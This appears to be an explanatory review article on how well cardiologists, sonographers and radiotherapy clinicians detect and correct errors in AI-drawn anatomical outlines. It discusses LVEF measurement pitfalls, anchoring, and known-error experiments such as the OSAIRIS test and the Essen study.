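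In a separate test, 20 people, from medical students to specialist radiologists, looked at 80 scans and guessed whether a person or the AI had drawn the outlines. In their comments on quality, they noted missed disease, normal bowel marked as tumour, and corners too sharp for a person to have drawn. One student wrote that borders often stopped short of the tumour's edge, especially where that edge was hazy. The specialists guessed correctly 67% of the time and the students 62%, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. They were not asked to judge whether an outline would produce a wrong measurement.

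The four categories are a useful checklist for an overlay of the heart, but the scores would need different weights. McCague and colleagues regard small disagreements about a tumour's boundary as clinically unimportant and expect them to lower the score by one point, from 7 to 6. But for LVEF, a small boundary error in one frame can be the most harmful error. The categories also describe only the region in a given image, so they leave out mistakes in choosing the image.

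### Errors that are hard to see

A 2 mm error in an outline may be little wider than the line drawn on the image. The public EchoNet-Dynamic videos are 112 by 112 pixels. If a video covers 16 cm of the body, each pixel is about 1.4 mm across, so a 2 mm error moves the outline by one or two pixels. Clinical scanners show finer detail, but ultrasound borders are rarely sharp enough for a viewer to locate them to within a millimetre or two.

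Leclerc, Smistad and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Segmentation using an Open Large-Scale Dataset in 2D Echocardiography*, list reasons for this: the contrast between muscle and blood is poor, brightness varies across the image, and the muscle's grainy texture changes with the angle between the probe and the tissue. Leclerc and colleagues, who created the CAMUS collection, had to write a detailed protocol before three cardiologists could trace its images consistently.

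Under that protocol, the papillary muscles and the trabeculae (small ridges of muscle on the inside of the wall) count by convention as part of the cavity, so the outline should pass behind them. Both are about as bright as the wall, so the most obvious edge between light and dark runs in front of them, and an outline that follows that edge can look better to an untrained eye.

The protocol also requires readers to treat tissue the same way at end-diastole and end-systole. This is difficult because the ridges press together as the heart contracts and can look like solid wall. If the software includes them in the cavity when the ventricle is full but not when it is emptiest, the end-systolic volume is too small and the LVEF too high.

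*AI-Assisted LVEF Assessment Using a Handheld Ultrasound Device* (Bisignani, Volpe and colleagues, 2025) compared LVEF measurements from a handheld ultrasound device with those from heart MRI in 49 patients. The limits of agreement were −12 to +14 points, and the disagreements were larger at higher LVEF values. The researchers suggest that papillary muscles and trabeculae made the border harder to trace in those hearts, but they did not examine the outlines to test this.

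Reviewers sometimes find subtle errors when they have a reason to look. *Performance of artificial intelligence for biventricular cardiovascular magnetic resonance volumetric analysis*, a 2022 study of heart MRI, lists faults that its authors identified by eye, including left ventricular outlines that were slightly too small, outlines that omitted the outflow tract (the channel leading to the aorta), and parts of the right atrium counted as right ventricle. But these reviewers were trying to explain why the AI's measurements differed from manual ones. In routine use, a clinician has no manual measurement to alert her to a possible error.

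How much an error matters also depends on what the outline is for. In radiotherapy, planning software uses the outline of a healthy organ to calculate how much radiation the organ will receive. The dose can fall steeply over a few millimetres next to the tumour, so leaving out a small part of the organ there matters more than leaving out a large part on the far side.

In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) recalculated radiation doses for 34 men who had received radiotherapy to the pelvis. They kept each patient's radiation plan fixed and replaced the clinicians' outlines with AI ones. In five patients, the AI outline of the bladder made an acceptable dose appear to exceed a limit. Four reviewers had separately rated the outlines by eye, and only one of those five had failed. But an outline could pass even if it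 needed corrections before use.

The most dangerous error went the other way. In one patient, the dose to the most heavily irradiated 2% of the rectum was over the limit when calculated from the clinicians' outline. The AI's outline missed the part of the rectum next to the target, so it gave a dose 4.25 gray lower (gray is the unit of absorbed radiation), which appeared acceptable. A reviewer judging the outline's general shape could easily give too little weight to the few millimetres that determined the result.

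### Errors that the outline does not show

An outline can match the image exactly and still give the wrong LVEF if the image is unsuitable. In heart ultrasound, the most common example is probably foreshortening. The slice has to pass through the apex to show the ventricle at its full length. If the probe is slightly out of position, the slice crosses the chamber at an angle and exits through a side wall. The image then shows a shorter, rounder ventricle with what looks like an apex. Even a perfect outline of this image will give volumes that are too small, and usually an LVEF that is too high.

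Foreshortening is common even among experienced staff. Sabo, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time guiding by deep learning during echocardiography to reduce left ventricular foreshortening*, studied sonographers who had each performed at least 2,000 examinations. Two of them scanned each patient, and a cardiologist then recorded three planes at once to establish the ventricle's true length. In the first 41 patients, the ventricle appeared 3–4 mm too short on average in the sonographers' images. It appeared at least 5 mm too short in 24–29% of their examinations, compared with 10% of the cardiologists'.

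The average effect was modest. The sonographers' mean end-diastolic volume was 117–118 mL, against 124 mL for the cardiologists. The sonographers' mean LVEF was one or two percentage points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. The effect on measurements could be much larger in individual patients with severe foreshortening.

The outline's length offers an indirect clue to foreshortening, because it should be similar in the apical views. Pettersen and colleagues give an example in which the ventricle measured 87 mm in the four-chamber view and 99 mm in the two-chamber view. Each outline could look correct, but the 12 mm difference indicates that the four-chamber image was foreshortened. Their guidance tool displays the lengths during the scan and changes colour when they differ by more than 3 mm. The tool used by Sabo and colleagues also warned the operator if the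 apex moved too much, since the true apex stays almost still while the rest of the ventricle contracts. Comparing lengths doesn't reveal foreshortening if both views are foreshortened by the same amount.

Other faults in the view can cause a bad outline, which a reviewer may notice before the fault itself. *Training and clinical testing of artificial intelligence*, a 2022 study, covers AI outlines of the right atrium on MRI scans of 3,795 patients. Quality control found 108 patients whose outlines were poor enough to affect the measured area. In 72 of them, the slice was in the wrong plane. Redrawing the outline on such an image would make the overlay look better, but the measurement would still be wrong.

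Badly chosen frames are harder to detect because the display normally shows only the frames the software selected. If the software picks an end-systolic frame slightly too early, the ventricle has not finished emptying. The outline is right for that frame, but the end-systolic volume is too large and the LVEF too low.

The rule for choosing the two frames can change the LVEF even when every outline is the same. *Aortic valve timing is critical for accurate estimation of MRI-derived ejection fraction*, a 2014 conference abstract, compared different rules in 46 patients whose ventricles had been segmented in every frame of an MRI recording. The researchers took the frames at which the aortic valve opened and closed as correct. Using the largest and smallest volumes instead, as many ultrasound programs do, gave an error of 4.7% for an LVEF of 35% and 6.4% for an LVEF of 70%. Across all the alternative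 rules, the errors ranged from 2.3% to 8.7%.

When software picks the frames from a plot of segmented area, one bad mask can create a false peak. *Echo-ODE*, a 2025 paper about making outlines consistent from frame to frame, describes smoothing the plot before finding its peaks and valleys. A reviewer can check the choice of frame by stepping through the neighbouring frames or by looking at the valves. In one example from the 2022 MRI study of both ventricles, the mitral valve was still partly open in the frame the AI had picked as end-diastolic, which suggested that it was the wrong frame.

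The overlay does not show whether the scale is wrong. The software converts pixels to centimetres using the distance in the body that each pixel spans. If that distance is set 5% too high, every length is 5% too long and every volume about 16% too large. The outline still fits the image, and the LVEF is still correct because the same factor applies to both volumes used to calculate it.

Finally, the software may measure a heartbeat that is atypical for the patient. In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, the time between beats and the amount of blood that enters the ventricle before each contraction both vary, so even a perfect pair of outlines from one beat can give an LVEF well above or below the patient's average. Averaging several beats reduces this error, and Pettersen and colleagues' software averaged three.

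Little research shows how well this works, however. A third of the Glasgow patients had a history of atrial fibrillation, but Pettersen et al., Sabo et al. and Bisignani et al. all excluded patients who had it during the examination. Dembi et al. found too few studies that reported results separately by heart rhythm to summarise them.

### A smooth outline where the image shows no border

The hardest case for a reviewer is a smooth, anatomically plausible outline on an image in which part of the wall is invisible. The reviewer has nothing to compare that part of the outline with, whereas leakage shows up as a mismatch between the outline and the image.

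Segmentation networks produce such outlines because they learn from images in which experts drew a complete border even where the wall was faint, using their knowledge of anatomy to fill the gap. The network learns to do the same, and it labels every pixel whether or not the image contains enough information to justify a label. Some networks are also designed to favor plausible shapes. Leclerc and colleagues describe one whose outlines have to fit a compact model of normal heart anatomy, which another network learned from examples. This prevents ragged or impossible outlines, but it also removes irregularities that might have alerted a reviewer.

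Such an outline may be a reasonable guess, but a reviewer can't tell a good guess from a bad one, and with a side wall missing, the error could be much more than 2 mm. The line may even make the border seem visible, because once an edge is drawn through a grey area, it is easy to interpret the nearby speckle as part of the wall. Bisignani and colleagues warn that the software may trace unclear borders incorrectly and calculate unrealistic volumes.

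These images are not rare. CAMUS includes patients regardless of image quality. Parts of the wall were invisible in some patients, and a cardiologist rated 19% of the images as poor. Leclerc and colleagues considered measurements from the poor images clinically unreliable and left those images out of their accuracy scores. Bisignani and colleagues also excluded patients with poor images, and 28 of the 108 studies in Dembi and colleagues' review removed examinations because of poor quality or missing views. Published accuracy figures are therefore least informative about the images on which an overlay is hardest to check.

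Software can avoid the problem by not giving a measurement. In Glasgow, the AI gave no LVEF for 39% of handheld scans and 23% of scans from a full-sized machine. Human readers gave none for an average of 24% of handheld scans and 23% of full-sized machine scans. The software may still have measured some scans in which the border wasn't visible. Detecting unreliable images automatically is a separate technical problem.

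A reviewer can at least hide the overlay before judging it. Playing the video also helps, since a wall that is invisible in a still frame may become visible when it moves. If she still can't see where she would draw the border, she has no basis for approving the software's outline. Campbell and colleagues cite an estimate that 10–15% of patients need a contrast agent, an injection that makes the blood look bright on ultrasound, before anyone can trace the ventricle accurately.

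## What do cardiologists and sonographers do with AI outlines of the heart?

Two randomized trials and a few smaller studies have examined how clinicians review AI outlines of the heart. The larger trial, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), tested whether cardiologists at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles would correct LVEF less often if the first outlines came from AI instead of a sonographer.

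The researchers asked 25 sonographers to trace the left ventricle in 3,769 stored ultrasound examinations from the summer of 2019. After excluding 274 examinations whose images were too poor to trace, the researchers randomly assigned the other 3,495 to two groups. In one group the reviewing cardiologist received the sonographer's outlines, and in the other the AI's. Ten cardiologists, with an average of nearly 13 years in practice, reviewed the outlines.

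The cardiologist could see each patient's whole examination, usually 60 to 120 videos, in the hospital's ordinary reporting software, with a set of outlines on one heartbeat. The AI was based on EchoNet-Dynamic, which predicts LVEF without using its own outline. In the trial, however, the LVEF was calculated from the outline by the method of discs, so the cardiologist could change it by dragging the border.

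Nobody told the cardiologists whether a person or the AI had drawn the outlines. When asked to guess, they were right for 32% of the examinations, wrong for 24% and unsure for 43%. They are therefore unlikely to have treated the AI's outlines more leniently because a computer had drawn them.

| | AI outlines | Sonographer outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the LVEF at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
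| Cardiologist changed it by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Change moved the LVEF across the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Median review time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Average difference between the final LVEF and an earlier reading | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |

The earlier reading in the last row is the LVEF that a cardiologist reported at the patient's original examination. The AI workflow also saved sonographers a median of about two minutes of tracing per examination.

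### Better outlines or less scrutiny?

Cardiologists might change fewer AI outlines because the outlines are better or because they check them less carefully. The earlier readings favour the first explanation. Cardiologists made those readings without seeing the trial's outlines, and the final values were closer to them in the AI group than in the sonographer group. If the reviewers had let more bad outlines through in the AI group, its final values should have been further from the earlier readings.

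The reviewers changed the LVEF at least slightly in most examinations. When He and colleagues planned the trial, they expected changes of more than 5 points in 5% of AI cases and 8% of sonographer cases. The actual rates were more than three times as high in both groups.

The evidence that cardiologists scrutinized the AI's outlines less is harder to interpret. Reviews were shorter in the AI group, but a cardiologist who makes fewer edits will finish sooner. When reviewers couldn't guess the source of an outline, they changed the AI's values by 1.9 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the sonographers' values. When they did guess, they changed the AI's values by about 3.5 points. Perhaps an outline with nothing odd about it gave them no clue to its source and no reason to edit it. Such an outline could be correct, or it could have a small error that is hard to see.

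There is stronger evidence of anchoring. In the AI group, the final LVEF differed from the AI's value by an average of 2.8 points and from the earlier reading by 6.3. The gap was similar in the sonographer group, where the final LVEF differed from the sonographer's value by 3.8 points and from the earlier reading by 7.2. He and colleagues attribute these gaps to "the anchoring effect of an initial assessment". They probably also arose in part because each starting outline came with a particular video and heartbeat, and the earlier reader may have measured different ones.

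Randomization provides a cleaner test, because chance decided whether each examination came with AI or sonographer outlines. The source of the outline made a difference of about 0.9 points to how close the cardiologists' final values were to the earlier readings. It would have made no difference if they had judged every ventricle afresh, so the starting outline must have influenced the result. This influence helped because the AI's outlines were, on average, the better starting point. With a bad outline, it would leave part of the error in the report.

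The trial therefore supports using this AI for the first tracing, but it can't show how well cardiologists catch its mistakes. The researchers planted no known errors, so they could count how often a cardiologist changed an outline but not how often one needed changing. In half of the AI cases, the final LVEF differed from the earlier reading by more than 5 points. Some of these differences come from ordinary variation between readers, but others may come from outline errors the reviewer missed.

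The main results also compare the earlier readings only with the final values, not with the AI's initial ones, so it is unclear how often the cardiologists' edits moved the LVEF closer to the earlier reading or further from it.

### Poor images

The AI's advantage over sonographers depended on image quality. On good images, cardiologists changed the AI's LVEF by 2.0 points on average and the sonographers' by 3.5. On poor images, which made up 19% of the total, they changed the AI's by 4.2 points and the sonographers' by 4.3. The confidence interval for the difference on poor images ran from about one point in the AI's favour to one point against it.

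Cardiologists changed the AI's values twice as much on poor images as on good ones, which is somewhat reassuring. They evidently noticed problems with many of the outlines on poor images, or at least trusted them less, but it is unknown whether they changed the values enough.

The 274 excluded examinations, 7% of those screened, are a more serious gap. An experienced sonographer had judged that the ventricle could not be traced in each one. Software may still outline such images, and those outlines are the hardest to check. In a hospital that runs the software on every examination, no sonographer would remove these cases first, so only the software's own quality check could reject them.

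The trial has other limits. It took place at one hospital, though the AI had been trained on another hospital's videos. Heo and colleagues note that some of the trial's authors invented the technology. The cardiologists reviewed stored examinations, so nobody could return to the patient and record a better view.

### Sonographers with 85 measurements to check

*Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers* (Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues, 2025) reports the second randomized trial, which took place in routine practice at Juntendo University Hospital in Tokyo. Four certified sonographers examined 585 patients over 38 days. Each morning, a computer program assigned the sonographer in the study booth to work with or without AI.

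On days when the sonographer used AI, they uploaded the images to commercial software called Us2.ai, which returned measurements in about two minutes. Trace lines on the images showed how the software had made the measurements. If a line or a value looked wrong, the sonographer measured again by hand. An expert echocardiologist, who did not know whether the sonographer had used AI, then reviewed and finalised the report.

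With AI, the average examination took 13.0 minutes instead of 14.3, while the number of measurements rose from 25 to 85. Sonographers completed about 17 examinations a day instead of 14 and reported less mental fatigue. Two reviewers who did not know which days had used AI rated 41% of the images from AI days as excellent, compared with 31% from the other days. Better images should make outlines easier to check.

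For nearly all parameters, more than 90% of the AI's values reached the final report without significant modification. The main exception was the diameter of the left ventricle, measured in a straight line across the chamber from wall to wall. Its acceptance rate was 86.7% at end-diastole and 70.6% at end-systole. The AI tended to slightly overestimate the size of large ventricles and slightly underestimate the size of small ones.

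The 70.6% figure is evidence that the staff did not accept everything the AI produced. Why this measurement stood out is less clear. The AI may have been worse at it, or its errors may have been easier to spot, since sonographers measure the diameter routinely and can quickly see where both ends of the line fall. The rate also depends on how large a change Sakamoto and colleagues counted as significant for each parameter.

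High acceptance of the other values could reflect accurate software, but the sonographers also had little time to check them. The entire 13 minutes would have allowed about nine seconds per value, and they must have spent most of that time scanning the patient. Checking took less work than this suggests, because one outline can produce several measurements. But some of the measurements were outside the sonographers' usual routine. The reports usually included ventricular strain, a measure of how much the heart muscle shortens during a beat, on AI days, but the sonographers never measured it on the other days.

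The patients were also easier to assess than average. They had come for screening examinations, most had normal hearts, and fewer than 4% were in atrial fibrillation. A sonographer who expects a normal result and sees a normal value will usually be right to accept it. The trial provides little evidence about how the same staff would check an enlarged, irregular ventricle on a poor image. Two employees of the software's Japanese distributor co-wrote the paper.

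### Why agreement with the final report proves little

The final values started out as the AI's values, so the two would match even if the AI were wrong and nobody noticed. Sakamoto and colleagues nevertheless present the close match as evidence that the AI kept its "diagnostic integrity".

A little algebra makes the problem clear. Suppose the true LVEF is T and the AI's value is T + e, where e is its error. A reviewer corrects a share k of that error, so that k is 0 if she changes nothing and 1 if she corrects the error completely. Then:

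final LVEF = T + (1 − k)e

AI's value − final LVEF = ke

A study that compares the AI with the final report measures the second line, which depends on the reviewer's behaviour as much as on the AI's error. The table shows the result when the true LVEF is 40% and the AI's value is 50%.

| Share of the error corrected | Final LVEF | AI's apparent error | Error left in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
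| None | 50% | 0 points | 10 points |
| 30% | 47% | 3 points | 7 points |
| All | 40% | 10 points | 0 points |

If the AI is judged by how much a reviewer changes its output, it looks worse the more of its errors she corrects, and it appears perfect if she changes nothing. The earlier readings in the Cedars-Sinai trial are useful because they provide an independent reference, which avoids this problem.

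*Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis substantially reduces workflow time* (Sun, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a small study from Seoul, compared a different AI system with a cardiologist who reviewed 40 examinations without seeing its output. The average difference in LVEF was zero, but the limits of agreement were about 10 points either way. A sonographer who measured the same examinations without AI had an equally wide spread and averaged about 3 points higher than the cardiologist. The AI was therefore competitive with the sonographer, but individual values could still be far enough off to affect treatment.

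An older study, *Computer-assisted determination of left ventricular endocardial borders reduces variability* (Maret, Brudin and colleagues, 2008), compared corrected ultrasound outlines with nuclear scans of the same hearts. The software predates modern deep learning, but readers used it in a similar way. It drew the ventricle's border, using a database of other hearts to fill in stretches that were not visible, and readers dragged the border where it looked wrong. Five experienced readers and two novices measured 59 patients, who had both scans within an hour of each other. The table gives the limits of agreement for LVEF and leaves out the average differences, which were small.

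| Comparison | Traced by hand | Software outline, corrected by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Novices against experts | ±11.4 points | ±5.5 points |
| Experts against the nuclear scan | ±13.4 points | ±14.0 points |
| Novices against the nuclear scan | ±16.3 points | ±15.2 points |

Starting from the same outline roughly halved the disagreement between novices and experts, but it barely changed how well either group agreed with the nuclear scan. Part of the remaining disagreement with the scan arises because it measures the heart differently. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between reviewers as accuracy. Reviewers who all start from the same outline and move it only a little will agree with one another even where the outline is wrong.

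The corrections seemed to help. When one reader accepted every outline unchanged, the limits of agreement with the nuclear scan were ±16.9 points, compared with ±14.0 for the experts' corrected outlines. In Maret and colleagues' study, the software took 79 seconds without corrections and 159 seconds with them, compared with 177 seconds for tracing by hand, so careful correction used up most of the time the software saved.

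### Less experienced readers and an AI number

A study led from Tokushima University in Japan found a similar pattern when readers saw an AI value without an outline. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted interpretation of systolic function by echocardiogram* (Yamaguchi, Kosaka and colleagues, 2023), five cardiologists estimated LVEF by eye in 48 patients with heart failure. The cardiologists had the minimum training needed to interpret heart ultrasound, typically about three months. A month later they repeated the task with the AI's LVEF on the screen. The reference was the average of measurements by five experts.

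When the five readers could see the AI's value, the spread of their readings (the standard deviation) fell from 6.1 to 2.5 points, and they agreed with one another slightly better than the experts did. Their typical error against the reference fell much less, from 7.5 to 5.6 points.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the error the readers shared. For each patient, the average squared error is approximately the square of this shared error plus the square of the spread between readers. The published averages give a shared error of about 4.4 points without the AI (√(7.5² − 6.1²)) and about 5.0 points with it (√(5.6² − 2.5²)). So the improvement came from a smaller spread between readers, and their shared error did not shrink.

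The AI's values averaged 5.8 points below the reference, which may explain the result. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring might have affected their results. They used only images of good or adequate quality. They also always showed the AI's value in the second session, so familiarity with the cases could have contributed to the results.

This AI estimated LVEF by direct regression, so the readers had no outline to check. A third session with software that calculates LVEF from outlines and displays them could have tested whether readers are less swayed by a wrong value when they can see the faulty outline behind it.

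### Has anyone tested cardiac readers with known errors?

Researchers can directly test whether clinicians catch bad outlines by altering some outlines by known amounts, mixing them with good ones, and counting how many of the altered outlines reviewers find and correct. Radiotherapy researchers have run such experiments, but no published study appears to have done so with outlines of the heart on ultrasound or MRI.

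*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review of the literature up to July 2026, concluded that no experiment had yet exposed sonographers to deliberately incorrect AI suggestions during live scanning. The controlled experiments on automation bias it describes come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. Sonographers might do better than the readers in those experiments because they can move the probe and measure again, or worse because they are scanning a patient under time pressure.

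Heart MRI studies offer slightly more direct evidence, since they record how reviewers judge or correct real AI outlines. *Performance of artificial intelligence for biventricular cardiovascular magnetic resonance volumetric analysis* compared AI measurements from 20 normal scans, before and after an experienced clinician corrected the outlines, with the manual measurements in the original clinical reports. Correction reduced the variation between the AI and manual measurements from 9.1% to 3.5% for the left ventricle's end-diastolic volume, but only from 5.0% to 4.5% for LVEF, probably because errors in the two frames had already partly cancelled out. Checking and correcting a scan took about four minutes, compared with twelve for tracing it by hand.

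The study is good evidence that a careful expert can improve AI outlines, but the expert was working on a research task, with clear images and several minutes for each scan. The study also didn't count the individual errors the expert found or missed.

Other MRI studies report only the reviewer's opinion. In *Clinical assessment of an AI tool for measuring biventricular parameters* (2024), a consultant radiologist agreed with 91% of the AI's outlines in 251 cases, including those with only minor faults. Disagreements were most common at the apex, where errors are relatively easy to see. In *Training and clinical testing of artificial intelligence*, two observers rated outlines of the right atrium as satisfactory, suboptimal or failed, and their ratings of 1,018 examinations matched closely. This agreement does not show that they caught every bad outline, because both could have overlooked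 the same subtle errors.

In *Automated quality control in image segmentation* (2019), reviewers scored each outline of the heart muscle by eye across 7,250 heart scans. A reviewer gave one poor outline a high score, while an automated check correctly predicted that it would overlap badly with the true structure. This single example doesn't show how often reviewers make this mistake.

The closest ultrasound evidence on how readers respond to AI errors comes from pregnancy scans. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) tested an AI that flagged abnormal findings, such as heart chambers of unequal size. The AI disagreed with the reference in 12% of cases. Readers agreed with the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. Some readers might have made the same mistakes unaided, and AI assistance still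 improved their overall performance considerably. The study did not test outlines, but it suggests that reviewers who benefit from an AI can also accept most of its errors.

*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Frings, 2026) reports a survey of 61 British consultant cardiologists, most of whom said they would treat AI as advice. If it contradicted their diagnosis, they said they would review the data, order another test or ask a colleague. But the questions were hypothetical and made the disagreement obvious, whereas a two-millimetre error in an outline is hard to notice.

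Some cardiologists resist AI advice, even when it is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) gave five cardiologists an AI for detecting severe narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The AI identified all 100 severe cases in the test, but the cardiologists' rate of diagnosis did not improve when they used it. None of the five consistently accepted its advice, and those who accepted it more often were more accurate.

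## How many outline errors do clinicians correct when the errors are known?

Radiotherapy departments check software-drawn outlines every day, and researchers there have run the kind of experiment that cardiology lacks. Before treatment, the patient has a CT scan, on which staff outline the target (the tumour and any nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells) and the organs at risk (healthy organs that the radiation should spare). Planning software then shapes the beams to fit these outlines. If the target outline misses part of the tumour, that part may get too little radiation, so a clinician reviews the outlines before treatment.

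AI often draws the first outline. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) reports that surveys suggest nearly half of clinicians have built AI outlining into their work. HospiMedica's *Radiotherapy Professionals Embrace AI as a Clinical Support Tool* describes interviews with 32 professionals at five English cancer centres, who routinely reviewed and refined the software's outlines. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance, *Auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), has separate headings for the checking process, automation bias and common errors.

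This routine makes reviewers fairly easy to study, because researchers can watch them edit a faulty outline in their usual software and then measure the remaining error in millimetres.

### The "Mystery Shopping" test

OSAIRIS is an open-source AI model that outlines organs at risk in the head and neck and in the male pelvis. Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge uses it for patients with head and neck or prostate cancer (Cambridge University Hospitals, *Artificial intelligence developed by and for the NHS at Addenbrooke's*). As part of its safety evaluation, Constantinou, Hoole, Wong and colleagues (*OSAIRIS*, 2025) tested whether clinicians would notice and correct errors in the model's output. They called the test "Mystery Shopping", after the practice of sending people posing as customers to check a shop's service.

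Clinicians removed 72% of the errors in the head and neck outlines and 81% of those in the prostate outlines. The researchers also found anchoring, which seemed stronger for some organs than for others.

The clinicians had time to check the outlines. OSAIRIS saved an average of 5.4 minutes (36%) per prostate case and 30.3 minutes (67%) per head and neck case. By these figures, reviewing and editing still took about 10 minutes for a prostate case and 15 for a head and neck case.

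The removal rates of 72% and 81% apply to one set of errors, and they are more reassuring if those errors were small. Almost anyone would correct an outline around the wrong organ, but a 3 mm shift along one edge is much easier to miss, so another set of errors could give very different rates. The abstract does not report the sizes of the errors, the number of clinicians who took part or the organs with the strongest anchoring.

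The team also found that editing time correlated more closely with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between two boundaries, than with the Dice coefficient. This suggests that clinicians spent their effort where the outline was conspicuously wrong. An outline that runs 2 mm inside the wall all the way round has no conspicuous error to attract their attention.

### Thirteen physicians in Essen

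A study at University Hospital Essen measured how much of each outline error physicians corrected in radiotherapy for bladder cancer, where the target moves and changes shape as the bladder fills. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff take a new scan at the start of each session and adjust the plan while the patient lies on the treatment table. Software carries the target outline over from an earlier scan to the new one, and a physician compares the two scans and corrects the outline.

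*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya et al., 2026) simulated this task with scans from past treatments. The researchers searched 213 treatment sessions for places where two software methods put the target's surface more than 5 mm apart, and chose 13 patches of surface. Each patch lay near a landmark, such as the pubic bone or a calcium deposit in the prostate. By lining up the two scans at the landmark, the researchers could work out where the patch belonged without relying on another physician's tracing.

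Thirteen physicians corrected outlines that contained these patches. They saw each case in three sessions, each time with an outline from a different method. Two of the methods stretched the old outline to fit the new anatomy, guided by AI outlines of the bladder and rectum, and the third copied the old outline onto the new scan unchanged. The physicians did not know which method had produced each outline. They had the original scan beside the new one and up to 100 minutes for ten cases.

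The main analysis compared the two stretching methods by checking, for each patch and physician, whether the outline that started further from the correct position also ended further from it. It did in 151 of 169 comparisons, or 89%. If the starting outline had made no difference, the figure would be expected to be about 50%.

In 119 of the 169 comparisons, the physicians made a larger correction to the worse outline, so they often recognised that it needed more work. But they stopped too early, leaving 70% of the starting error on average. At that rate, a patch 10 mm out of place ended up about 7 mm out of place.

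Individual physicians corrected between none and 57% of the error. Those with more than two years of outlining experience corrected 12 to 13 percentage points more than those with less, but those with over four years did no better than those with two to four. The paper's abstract gives a different figure for the average correction, between 16% and 50%. By either figure, at least half of the typical error remained after the physician's corrections.

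The same physician, looking at the same scan, left the outline in different places depending on where the software had first drawn it. Disagreement with the researchers about where the target belonged would not explain this, because a physician with a firm but mistaken idea of the correct border would have moved both outlines to the same wrong place.

Guberina and colleagues merged the 13 physicians' corrected outlines into a consensus, but this helped little, and about 62% of the starting error remained. Merging outlines averages out individual errors but cannot remove a bias that all the contributors share. Many radiotherapy studies use this kind of consensus as their reference standard, which is risky if the contributors all started from the same AI outline.

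The remaining errors had a modest effect on the radiation dose. Planners add a safety margin around the target to allow for movement and mistakes. The less accurate method had left slivers of the target outside its outline. With a 3 mm margin, 38% of these slivers would have received too little radiation before the physicians' corrections and 23% after them. A 7 mm margin reduced the share to 8%. The slivers were also small, typically 1.4% of the target. Errors that fall in different places from day to day also partly even out over a course of treatment.

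The study probably made the physicians look worse than they would in routine work, because the researchers chose places where at least one method had gone badly wrong and because the target is harder to check than an organ. The target includes tissue that only might contain cancer, and part of its border follows a rule in a treatment protocol rather than a visible edge. The study took place at a single hospital.

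### Can most errors be removed if each is only partly corrected?

The Cambridge and Essen results seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. Constantinou and colleagues counted the errors that clinicians removed, while Guberina and colleagues measured the distance that remained after correction. Depending on the counting rule, an error that was only partly corrected can count as removed.

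Suppose a researcher considers an error removed once the outline is within 5 mm of the correct position. A reviewer then corrects exactly 30% of each of four errors:

| Starting error | Error after the edit | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 mm | 3.9 mm | Yes |
| 6.0 mm | 4.2 mm | Yes |
| 6.5 mm | 4.6 mm | Yes |
| 12.0 mm | 8.4 mm | No |

Under the 5 mm rule, the reviewer has removed 75% of the errors, close to the rates in the OSAIRIS test, even though 70% of each error remains. The rule is hypothetical, and Constantinou and colleagues may have used a stricter one.

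The kind of error probably matters too. A clinician who finds an outline around the wrong structure is likely to delete it and start again, so the new outline doesn't build on the faulty one. If the outline is roughly right but 6 mm too wide on one side, she is more likely to drag the border inward until it looks reasonable. Reviewers may therefore remove most gross errors completely but leave much of each moderate error in place. This would also explain why Constantinou and colleagues found anchoring even though clinicians removed most of the errors.

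For a measurement, how far the outline remains from the correct position matters more than how many errors were corrected. In the simplified ventricle described earlier, a 2 mm error at end-systole raised the LVEF from 49% to 59%. If a cardiologist corrected 30% of that error, the LVEF would still be 56%.

### Better agreement without better accuracy

Arjmandi and colleagues found a similar pull in prostate cancer, using AI outlines that had not been selected for errors. Two oncologists, each with over ten years' experience, outlined 15 patients by hand. Two months later they began correcting AI outlines of the same patients. They did each task twice, at least two weeks apart, and believed they were seeing 30 different patients.

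The AI made the oncologists' outlines much more consistent with one another. The Dice coefficient between their outlines rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with AI for the target, and from 0.76 to 0.90 for the rectum. A department that judged the software by this agreement would have called it a clear success.

To assess accuracy, a panel of three specialists produced reference outlines for these patients and ten more. The table gives the average Dice coefficient against those outlines, with the first oncologist's result listed before the second's.

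| Structure | AI outline, unedited | Drawn by hand | AI outline, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.74 | 0.85 and 0.83 | 0.81 and 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 and 0.86 | 0.81 and 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 and 0.91 | 0.94 and 0.94 |

Editing improved the AI's target outlines, but both oncologists had drawn better ones without the AI. Their edits closed only about two-thirds of the gap between the AI's outlines and their own hand-drawn ones. For the rectum, one oncologist did worse with the AI. The other had the same Dice coefficient either way, but the larger distances between that oncologist's outline and the reference grew from about 3 mm by hand to 6 mm with the AI. For the bladder, which has a clear edge on CT, the AI's initial outline was good and the edited version was at least as good as manual work.

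The errors affected a measurement calculated from the outlines. In nine patients per oncologist, the researchers kept the radiation plan fixed and changed only the outlines. An average of 13% of the rectum received at least 65 gray with the reference outlines, compared with 21% with one oncologist's edited AI outlines. Both values were within the department's limit of 25%, but 21% leaves much less room before a planner would have to alter the treatment.

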